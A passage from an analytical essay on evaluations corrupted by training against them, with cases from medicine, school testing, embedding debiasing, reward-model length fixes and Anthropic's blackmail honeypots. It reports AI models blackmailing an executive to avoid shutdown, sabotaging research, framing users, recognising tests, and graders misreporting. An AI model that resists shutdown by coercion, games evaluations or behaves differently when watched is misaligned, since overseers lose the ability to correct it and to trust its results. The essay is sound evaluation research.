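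The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the organisers changed the rules to try to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, but excess deaths again led them to stop early. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.

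Doctors who had only counted extra beats would have considered the treatment a success, because the drugs did suppress them. Displacement is probably the closest of the five explanations, since the drugs removed the irregularity that doctors were measuring and added a danger that they were not. The investigators did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths, but they could stop the trial because they had counted deaths and had a placebo group for comparison.

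### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers have studied a case closer to model training, in which schools adapt to the test used to judge them. Daniel Koretz, who has worked at the RAND Corporation and Harvard, has for decades studied score inflation, meaning gains in test scores that exceed the gains in what pupils know. Researchers usually look for it by comparing results on a test that carries rewards or penalties with results on an audit test, which covers similar material but carries few or none. In the United States the audit test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils.

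Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s. The state used the results to decide which schools got cash rewards and which it would place under supervision (Harp, 1995). Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test and slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the gains on the state test were "bogus". In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

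Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise later. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the gain from 1994 to 1998 was still statistically significant after researchers examined whether the state had excluded too many weak pupils from the sample. The reforms may have been helping all along and taken time to show results, but the early rise on the state test was poor evidence that they were helping.

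*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the Texas state test and NAEP in standard deviations, which put different tests on a common scale. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. Reading had probably improved, but the gains on the state test were two or three times as large as those on NAEP. The state test also suggested that black and Hispanic pupils were catching up with white pupils, which the NAEP results hardly supported.

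An earlier experiment came closer to isolating the cause. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial test with another after 1986. Third-grade maths scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched, then recovered. In 1990 the researchers gave 840 pupils in 36 schools the old test, which nobody had been preparing them for. After the researchers adjusted for the age of the norms, the median school scored about six academic months lower on the old test than on the new one.

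Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so the researchers also gave some pupils a second version of the current test, with different questions and no consequences. Their scores were within one academic month of the official ones, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem. New questions from the same test reproduced the high score, as they would with the lie detector, but a different test did not. On a further test, with similar content but different question formats, maths scores were seven months below the official ones. The evidence was weaker in reading, where pupils scored three months lower on that further test but the median school did about as well on the old test as on the current one.

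### How teaching to a test inflates scores

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe score inflation in a way that also applies to training. They treat a test score ζ as a function of many elements of performance, π₁, π₂ and so on. The effective weight of element i is ∂ζ/∂πᵢ, the rate at which the score rises as performance on that element improves. Each element also has some importance for what the test is meant to measure. Scores can become inflated where an element's effective weight differs from its importance. The two must differ for some elements in any broad subject, because a test of an hour or two leaves most of the subject out.

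Teachers can raise test scores by moving lesson time from untested topics to tested ones. Their pupils do improve on the tested topics, but the test no longer represents the rest of the subject. This is much like narrow suppression. Teachers can also coach pupils in details that should not matter. One preparation book for a Massachusetts test noted that questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, and advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. This lets a pupil answer correctly without understanding the theorem, which looks more like evasion, although the pupil isn't trying to deceive anyone.

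Some critics doubt that score gaps prove inflation. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues that we should expect pupils to improve more on a test that follows their state's curriculum than on a general one. This is a fair point and could explain part of the gap in Texas. Koretz answered in an interview with Education Week (2008) that alignment does not prevent inflation, because teachers can still neglect important material that the test omits. Another critique, *Source of Lake Wobegon*, complains that the evidence is sparse and relies on an unidentified district with unidentified tests. The complaint is reasonable for the 1991 experiment, but the comparisons with NAEP use public results.

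An inflated test can still be informative. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state tests with NAEP between 2009 and 2024 and found that state results overstated progress by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. It also estimated a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 between the two sets of trends after allowing for measurement error. NAEP tests fairly small samples, so a corrected state trend was sometimes a better guide to the true NAEP trend than NAEP's own noisy result. A metric under pressure can apparently keep much of its value if there is an audit test to estimate its bias.

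Audit tests have limits too. NAEP covers only a few grades and does not run every year, and critics can dispute whether it measures the right things. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed putting audit questions inside the main test, on neglected topics or in unfamiliar formats, and comparing scores on them with scores on the predictable questions. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* describes the first three trials, in which the audit questions worked as expected in many of the comparisons but not all.

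### How far the comparison goes

Model training is probably worse than either case in one respect, because training against a detector can exploit any feature of an answer that affects the flags, even one that nobody has noticed. Nobody adjusted the heart drugs during the trial to suppress more beats. Teachers do adapt, but they know the test only roughly, and most of them presumably want their pupils to learn the subject. The modest score inflation on recent state tests is therefore little reassurance about lie detectors.

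AI developers also have no measure as clear as a count of deaths. Fact-checkers can miss a lie, and many properties developers care about, such as what a model would do with more power, are much harder to check than a factual claim. A developer with a held-out measurement is more like the researchers using NAEP, who had to defend their audit test as well as use it.

Developers can run experiments that doctors and teachers cannot. A company can copy its model before the training, then train one copy with the penalty and the other without it. It can give both copies the same questions as often as it likes, with the unpenalised copy as the control. If the number of flagged answers falls nearly as much for the control as for the penalised copy, the penalty did little, and something in the ordinary training either made the model more honest or damaged the detector. Fact-checking both copies' answers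 would help to show which.

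## Bias removal judged by the measure it removes

An early case of circular evaluation in machine learning comes from research on gender bias in word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers learned from a large body of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, but the vectors also reflect stereotypes in the text. When researchers used a popular embedding to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", they got "homemaker".

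Bolukbasi and colleagues, in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), measured the bias of a word by how far its vector w points along the line between "she" and "he":

bias(w) = w · (he − she).

A word with a bias of zero leans toward neither gender. To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) estimated a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and subtracted each word's component along it, except for words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. In *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* (2018), Zhao and colleagues instead trained new vectors that keep most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which users can drop. They reported that this reduced the bias by 35%.

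Both teams counted smaller projections on the gender direction as evidence of success. The first method was nearly guaranteed to produce this result, because a subtracted component measures as zero whatever else remains in the vector. Neither team relied on projections alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues had people rate the embedding's analogies before and after the change, though the analogies depend on the same direction. Zhao and colleagues found less gender bias in a program that used their vectors to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

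### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both sets of vectors with other measures. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, judged by the original vectors, and used a standard algorithm to sort the treated vectors into two clusters without labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested whether it could predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. Finally, they correlated each word's original bias with the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours.

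| Test | Bolukbasi and colleagues, before → after | Zhao and colleagues, standard → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender (chance 50%) | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy (chance 50%) | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

They also repeated three tests of whether women's names are closer than men's to words for family or the arts, and men's names closer to words for careers, mathematics or science. All three associations remained statistically significant in both embeddings, though one result was only just significant (p = 0.047).

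So much of the bias survived because removing one direction removes only one term from the squared distance between two words, which is the sum of their squared differences along every direction. "Nurse" and "receptionist" already had similar gender projections, so that term was tiny and the two words stayed about as close as before. This is evasion in the sense used earlier, because "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he" but is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

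Gonen and Goldberg themselves used the projection to decide which words counted as male or female. This is legitimate, even though the projection was nearly worthless for measuring bias in the treated vectors, because they computed it on the untreated vectors, where they consider it a great indicator of bias.

The treatment did remove some of the information, since the classifier's error rate on Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors rose from under 2% to 11%. Gonen and Goldberg show that the stereotypes can still be recovered, but not that they would affect a real application. They argue that a program screening CVs could use the remaining cues, which is plausible, but they did not build one.

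### Reward models and two sets of answers

Word vectors stay fixed after they are edited, whereas a language model in training adapts to the edited measure. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) analyses in detail the further problem this creates.

A reward model scores answers. Developers train it on comparisons in which people, or other models, picked the better of two answers, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. People making these comparisons tend to pick the longer answer, so reward models learn to favour length, and the language models trained on their scores learn to pad. A common fix is to estimate how much of the score comes from length and subtract that part. Other fixes do the same for flattery or formatting.

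How a developer judges such a fix depends on which answers they examine. The *audit distribution* is a fixed collection of prompts and answers on which the developer estimates the effect of length and later checks that the fix has removed it. The *policy-induced distribution* consists of the answers the language model gives after training on the corrected reward ("policy" is the usual term for the model being trained). The two differ because training moves the model towards answers that still score highly under the corrected reward.

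### Why the audit always finds zero

Suppose the audit contains four answers. Length L is 1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. Confidence C is 1 for a confident answer and −1 for a hedged one. The reward model scores each answer as 2L + C.

| Answer | L | C | Original score | Score minus 2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, confident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Long, hedged | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Short, confident | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
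| Short, hedged | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Long answers have an average score of 2 and short ones −2, so a regression of score on length and confidence gives length a coefficient of 2. After the developer subtracts 2L from each score, where L is 1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, both groups average 0 and the coefficient of length is 0. The coefficient of confidence is 1 before and after the subtraction.

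This works for any scores and any number of features. The fitted coefficients are

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR̃],

where Φ is the list of features, R̃ is the reward model's score and E is an average over the audit answers. If the developer subtracts gᵢφᵢ, the fitted contribution of feature i, and runs the same regression again, the new coefficient of feature i is exactly zero and the others do not move. It would be zero even if readers really did value length and the subtraction had ruined the reward model. A developer who cites it as evidence that the fix worked is citing a property of regression.

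With the KL penalty described earlier, the optimal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(R̃/β). If the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with covariance matrix Σ, and the reward is linear in those features with coefficients c, training shifts the average features by Σc/β.

Suppose β is 1, each feature has a variance of 1, and length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 in the starting model's answers because its longer answers contain more hedging. Under the original reward, average length shifts by 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and average confidence by 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. Under the corrected reward, which is just C, average length shifts by −0.5 and average confidence by 1.

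The fix therefore makes the model's answers more confident as well as shorter, although the reward for confidence never changed. The reward for length had kept confidence low, because long answers contained hedges. The audit does not show this, because length and confidence are uncorrelated in its four answers.

### Possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing the model trained with it to the model trained without it. They check whether the average true reward, the quality the developer actually wants, went up or down. They also check whether the fix changed another spurious feature, meaning one that makes no difference to the true reward once the remaining features are known.

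| True reward | Other spurious features stay put | Another spurious feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Substitution is a form of the displacement discussed earlier. Overcorrection has two possible causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case subtracting a fraction of that amount would help. Alternatively, the feature may have carried real information, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer, and then no fraction helps. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying a range of fractions to tell which cause applies. They add that the outcome can depend on the choice of audit answers, for instance on whether people or AI judges labelled them.

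Research on image recognition has documented a similar effect with shortcuts, which are features, such as a background or a watermark, that predict the label in the training images but not in use. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, documented in 2023, in which mitigating one shortcut makes a classifier rely more on another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that the usual evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids specific known shortcuts. Such evaluations can easily miss an increased reliance on other shortcuts.

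### What no audit score can distinguish

The main theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* is that no score computed on the audit distribution, even one that uses the true reward of every audit answer, can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection.

The proof builds four cases that share the same audit answers, reward model, fix and true reward, and differ only in the starting model. The reward model's score is length + confidence + accuracy, the true reward is accuracy alone, and the fix subtracts length. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit. The table shows the changes the fix causes when β = 1. One sign is flipped from the published proof to match the example above.

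| Correlation of length with confidence, starting model | Correlation of length with accuracy, starting model | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Any audit score must be the same in all four cases because its inputs are the same. Perfectly accurate grades for the audit answers do not help tell the cases apart, since they measure how good those answers are but not which answers the trained model will give. Adding more questions or features to the audit does not help either.

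This problem goes beyond circularity, because a true-reward grade doesn't influence the fix and so counts as a held-out measurement by the definition used so far. It still fails here because the developer applies it to the wrong answers.

The theorem shows that an audit can fail, which four hand-built cases are enough to prove, but it doesn't show how often audits fail. It also assumes that the model reaches the optimum of its training objective, that features are normally distributed and that rewards are linear, though Lamparth and colleagues argue that the last two assumptions only make the algebra easier. More importantly, it assumes that the audit answers come from a different distribution than the starting model's own answers. If a developer instead audits the starting model's answers and knows β, weighting each answer by exp(R̃/β) gives an estimate of what training will do. This estimate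 becomes unreliable when the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Audit scores have some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models and compared their accuracy on RewardBench, a popular set of fixed answer pairs, with how highly the other reward models scored the resulting answers. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model only picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. These correlations are strong enough to help in choosing a reward model, but far too weak to certify a fix.

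Many audits also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings and ranking accuracy unchanged, but it doubles the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, so training changes the model less. Subtracting a feature usually alters the spread of the scores, so a fix can also change training this way without affecting a ranking benchmark.

### What would be enough

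A second theorem gives a test that is sufficient to identify the outcome. The developer trains one model with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then measures the true reward and every spurious feature on each model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by exactly these quantities, so the proof is short and most of the theorem's substance is in its assumptions.

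Some of these conditions are technical. Rewards and features must be bounded, and no feature may be a combination of the others. It must also be possible to change one feature of an answer while keeping the rest fixed. This isn't always possible with text. For example, a three-word answer can't gain twenty exclamation marks without getting longer.

The harder requirements are a measure of the true reward and a complete list of the spurious features. Nobody has a measure of the true reward for open-ended answers, so developers have to use a stand-in such as factual accuracy. A complete list of spurious features may be impossible in principle. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that developers cannot in general tell from training data alone which features are shortcuts, because two different causal explanations can fit the same data. A developer can therefore show at most that none of the features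 on a chosen list has changed. The test also compares only averages, so it would miss a fix that made half the answers overconfident and the other half underconfident.

### A length penalty in practice

To see whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, against a publicly available reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds. This penalty works on the same principle as a fitted coefficient, although the amount per token was set in advance.

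They then tested the models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which asks for short written answers to factual questions, and had the models give a probability that each answer was right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
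| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended, but it also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by 15 points. The model's stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 would be guessing. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked and did no harm.

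Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with the pressure moving from length to confidence. That fits their definitions, because confidence changed and accuracy fell. But the model became overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, 15 from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. Overcorrection with a small side effect on confidence would produce much the same result.

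Their explanation is still plausible. Earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence, and a length penalty discourages hedging. But the researchers did not directly test whether the reward for confidence caused the change, or check whether the penalised models refused more questions. The accuracy interval at λ = 8 is very wide, which suggests that accuracy fell far more with some seeds than with others. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be noise. The experiment also covered only one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

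Flattery did not replace length in the experiment. The rate at which models abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back showed no significant change, though it was already 65% before training, so there may have been little room for it to rise. There was some reason to expect an increase in flattery. In a separate analysis of 14,375 answers by eight models to people who had behaved badly in a personal conflict, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a penalty on length might favour them.

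### Two published fixes, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published fixes for length bias on five reward models. They generated 64 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a substitute for full training that takes less compute.

The first fix, by Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length across all answers and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas reward models are used to compare answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones, and the correlation for one of them went from +0.09 to −0.23. On a set of maths problems, the fix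 had the opposite effect, and all five reward models favoured longer answers afterwards.

The damage was modest. An AI judge compared the answers picked with the fix to those picked without it, adjusting for length. The fix's win rate was significantly below 50% for two of the reward models (48.7% and 48.2%) and significantly above it for two others (50.4% and 51.2%). The clearest harm was on the maths problems, where accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The pooled correlation did not show which reward models would do worse.

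The second fix comes from Fein, Lamparth and others, so the team was partly testing its own work. It removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with gender in word vectors. On the general instructions, it brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models, and the answers chosen with it won significantly more than half of the comparisons for four of them. For the fifth, they won only 46.2%, the worst result for either fix. Removing a direction can work quite well, but the team had to compare the chosen answers to find out which models it had worked for.

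### Thirty published mitigations

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none with the evidence needed to certify success. In five, including the two whose fixes they had tested themselves, quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better answers from the trained model but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen either did not measure or did not isolate the fix's effect on the quality of the trained model's answers.

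"None of 30" sounds worse than it is. The twelve did look at the answers that matter, and some of their gains are large. Liu and colleagues, for example, raised their model's win rate on a standard comparison from 33% to 52%, after adjusting for length, while making its answers shorter. A hidden side effect could have offset some of that gain, but the result is decent evidence that the model improved. The label of failure is also applied loosely to the five cases. One of them, a method that balances long and short answers in the training data, won 44% of comparisons with ordinary training on one dataset but 57% on another. In a second case, the original researchers considered the drop in quality statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

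The standard for certified success is stricter still, because it allows no other spurious feature to move by more than statistical noise. Noise shrinks as a study grows, so a large enough study would probably detect some movement, however trivial, after almost any fix. Lamparth and colleagues mention tolerances based on effect size as an alternative, which seems more sensible for a developer deciding whether to use a fix, since a contaminated success is still an improvement.

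Dropping the extra measurements on those grounds would be a mistake, because nobody can measure the true reward directly and a single proxy can be badly misleading. In the length-penalty experiment, a model lost a quarter of its correct answers on TriviaQA, but its MMLU score did not reflect the loss.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a fix with at least two different starting models and reporting the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers. These checks are not very demanding, and cost is a poor reason to skip them, since the team ran all its own experiments through paid access to other models or on a single GPU.

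## Training on scenarios that resemble the test

The best-documented case of training on data that resembles a test is Anthropic's effort to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people, which Kutasov and colleagues describe.

### The agentic misalignment test

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios for testing what it calls agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent takes harmful action on its own initiative to advance a goal. An agent here is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account, instead of only chatting. In the best-known scenario, the model works as an assistant at an invented company. It reads emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model threatens to expose the affair.

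Researchers call a test scenario a honeypot when it offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave. In one honeypot, Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Kutasov and colleagues, and models from other companies did it too. Anthropic later added honeypots in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes.

The researchers mostly blame the misbehavior on a gap in training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. When the models were given tools and a dramatic plot, they apparently relied on what they had learned from internet text, including science fiction about rogue AIs. In the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name. If changing a name has that much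 effect, a fix aimed at a few scenarios may well not carry over to others.

### Lookalike scenarios and advice

The team first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting invented honeypots. The average rate of misbehaviour on the three kinds of test scenario fell from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given how closely the training data resembled the test.

Next the team gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the answers, for example to be open about its uncertainty and deeply opposed to deception. The team removed these instructions before training. The new answers discussed the ethics of the situation more explicitly, whereas the earlier ones often just ignored the bait. The rate fell to about 3%, then to about 1% with a dataset roughly three times as large.

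The last dataset instead contained chats in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. Nobody threatens to shut the assistant down, and it has no chance to blackmail anyone. In one chat, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a threshold and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test.

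| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Lookalike scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Lookalike scenarios, explicit ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models do equally well on this test. Kutasov and colleagues also gave them an automated alignment assessment, which covers a much broader range of misbehaviour and which they had not used to build either dataset. Training on the lookalike scenarios did not improve the results of this assessment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour.

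They conclude that training on lookalikes is risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". The original 22% was a useful warning because the model's problems went beyond blackmail. Training on lookalikes removed the warning but left most of the other problems in place, an example of the narrow suppression described earlier. After training on advice, both measurements improved. How well the blackmail test reflected the effect of training therefore depended on the kind of training, just as Prentice said that the usefulness of a surrogate endpoint depends on the treatment.

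### How strong the comparison is

The two datasets differ in how their answers were written as well as in how closely they resemble the test. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the model trained on advice still misbehaved 19% of the time. The model trained on lookalike scenarios misbehaved only 3% of the time without such a rewrite, although it had about ten times as much data. So moving away from the test probably made the training less efficient, and better answers more than made up for it. A fairer comparison would rewrite the lookalike answers in the same way.

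The 1% for the advice model isn't fully independent of the test either. To create the advice data, the team first gave a model a summary of the behaviour it was worried about, an AI's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The team also says that trying many variants of its datasets was one of the most important parts of the work. If it chose among them by their honeypot scores, the test would have influenced the training through the developers' choices, even though none of the data looks like a honeypot. This influence is much weaker than that of training on scenarios that resemble the test, but it makes the broader assessment the more important result.

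That assessment also has weaknesses. It was an older version of a tool built by the same company, and the comparison used variants of one model, Sonnet 4. Anthropic also tends to use Claude models as graders. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, warns that when evaluators come largely from the same model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For example, a Claude judge might favor the thoughtful tone of answers that Claude had rewritten.

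There is some evidence that Claude judges can be badly wrong. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked Claude judges whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript the model had refused for ethical reasons, so the correct answer was no. When told that a "no" would be used to train such refusals away, five Claude judges gave the wrong answer in 62% to 86% of calls. The researchers chose subjects that Claude models care about, such as mass surveillance, so these rates don't apply to judging blackmail. A general leniency would also affect both of Kutasov and colleagues' models, so it wouldn't explain why one did better. The direction of their result is probably right, but an assessment with graders from other companies would be more convincing.

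### The models Anthropic released

Anthropic used lookalike scenarios in training two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, from September 2025, reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a deceptive action twice in about 52,000 prompts from the expanded test.

Two in 52,000 is a very precise result, but only for prompts of this kind. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the test suite as many similar variants of three core scenarios. The suite therefore samples closer to three than 52,000 distinct situations in which a model might misbehave.

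Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model in situations unlike its training data. This fits their experiments but is weaker evidence, because the later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways besides not being trained on scenarios that resemble the test.

Sonnet 4.5's overall score for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's broad audit was also more than 50% better than that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. In a version of the audit that used auditors and judges from three companies, it had the lowest score of the models tested, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. If the lookalike scenarios did as little for the broad assessment as the experiments suggest, they explain little of these results, and Sonnet 4.5 had plenty of other new training.

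Two outside groups tested an early version of the model and also found less misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4, but the institute built its tests partly on the agentic misalignment scenario, so they may have been close to the training data. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception, whereas other models had rates of up to 12% on some tasks. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it detected that it was being tested.

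In the institute's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 remarked unprompted that it might be in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspected a link to its safety training, which now covered behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Training on similar scenarios may therefore have weakened the test by teaching the model both the right answer and what a test looks like.

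Anthropic removed all honeypot-like prompts from the training of Opus 4.5 and used advice to users instead, according to its *System Card* (2025) for the model. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned less often that it was being tested, but the rate climbed during training and ended near Sonnet 4.5's, so honeypot-like prompts cannot have been the only cause of these mentions. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind a prompt also taught it to suspect a test. However, suppressing awareness of being tested had less effect on Opus 4.5. It slightly raised the blackmail rate in some settings and did not change the results for sabotage or framing.

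Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. That score is circular evidence for Haiku 4.5 but not for Opus 4.5, where it suggests that the advice training carried over to a different setting. How far it carried over is unclear, because Opus 4.5 often recognises the test. Anthropic stopped using these scenarios as its main evidence about agentic misalignment for that reason. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model says it suspects a test significantly more often than earlier models did, although the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

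### When the fault is narrow

A single jailbreak is the easiest case for judging the exception that Kutasov and colleagues make for narrow faults. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions whenever a user asks for them in a certain kind of role-play. A developer writes thousands of such prompts, trains the model to refuse them and tests it on new ones.

The exception is sound if the developer only wants to block that jailbreak, because narrow suppression is then the goal and the new prompts sample the whole of the target property. Checking whether an answer contains dangerous instructions is also much easier than checking whether a model is honest. A better score is therefore good evidence that the developer has blocked this jailbreak, but poor evidence that the model resists jailbreaks in general, since attackers will move on to another trick.

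Even a narrow fix can generalize too broadly. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to make Gemini 3 Flash ask for clarification when a question is underspecified. Each training example looked reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". On a test of only vague questions, the fix would have looked like a complete success. For the jailbreak, the developer should also test harmless role-play, in case the model now refuses that too.

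It is harder to know beforehand whether a fault is narrow. Blackmailing an executive to avoid a shutdown looks like a very specific failing, and someone who had seen only that scenario could have patched it in good faith. The sabotage and framing scenarios revealed the broader problem. A developer can check for this fairly easily by training on one kind of scenario and testing on related kinds left out of training. If the fault persists in those tests, it was not narrow. Its disappearance would be encouraging, but that result depends on which kinds of scenario the developer counted as related.

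### Near and far in other experiments

Several other teams have measured how far the effects of safety training spread. Two of the studies concern midtraining, a stage between pretraining on a huge body of general text and the fine-tuning that makes a model a useful assistant.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AI behaves badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

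The test closest to the training documents used multiple-choice questions that had also served as starting points for those documents. As expected, the copy trained on good behaviour ranked first and the copy trained on bad behaviour ranked last. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less similar to the documents. On all but two of the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour scored about the same. The exceptions were a blackmail test, where good examples helped, and a test of concern for people's well-being, where bad examples helped. On tests with tools, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

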